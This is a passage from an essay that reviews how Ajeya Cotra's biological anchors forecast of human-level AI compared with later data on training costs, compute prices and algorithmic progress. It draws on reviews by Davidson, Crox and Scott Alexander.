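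The cost of the most expensive known runs has grown more slowly than 3.5 times a year in the last few years. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, that rate would have led to a run costing about $2.6 billion by July 2026, and even a rate of 2.4 would have led to one costing about $740 million. The known increase over those 40 months was tenfold, or only about a doubling each year. Cost growth for the very largest runs has probably slowed somewhat, as GPT-5 suggests, and some of the most expensive runs of 2026 are probably missing from the record.

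### What later reviews concluded

Cotra expressed doubts about a billion-dollar run in August 2022, the month OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and attributed them to the fall in technology shares. She was right to lower the odds, but lack of money doesn't seem to be why the run didn't happen. OpenAI spent enough on research computing in 2024 to pay for several billion-dollar runs. Denain and Wu report that only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of released models. If total spending had been five times the cost of the final runs, a ratio within the range Cotra expected, the same budget would have included $1 billion for final runs.

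In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's biological anchors model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. John Crox published a review of Davidson's model in 2025, using Epoch AI's data, and Scott Alexander applied Crox's numbers to Cotra's model as well in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on spending and the price of computation, but badly wrong about algorithms.

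Alexander compares yearly growth rates rather than dollar amounts, so his verdict on spending doesn't settle whether $1 billion was a good forecast for 2025. His verdict is also generous to Cotra's growth forecast, because the 1.4 times a year he gives for her is her rate for after 2025. Before then, she expected spending to quadruple each year. Over five years, spending would grow about 5-fold at 1.4 times a year, 80-fold at the measured 2.4, and 1,000-fold if it quadrupled each year. Part of the difference comes from how Crox divides up the growth. He counts longer training runs separately from willingness to spend, but in Cotra's model a longer run costs more, so it counts as spending.

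Cotra's original figures come close to the amount of computation Grok 4 used. They imply that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. She overestimated spending by a factor of about two and underestimated FLOP per dollar by a similar factor, so the two errors almost cancel. Her 2022 correction would have made the estimate less accurate. At the revised rate of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion would have bought nearly eight times as much computation as Grok 4 used.

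Nothing offset Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no system can yet do. Alexander points to later research showing that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Over five years, the gap between her estimate of 30 percent a year and the later estimate of 200 percent compounds to a 65-fold error in what a given amount of computation can achieve, compared with a twofold error in spending.

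When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander thinks that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. He also cites an earlier objection by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research that Cotra's model was overconfident because she had entered growth in algorithmic efficiency and in the price of computation as single numbers instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.
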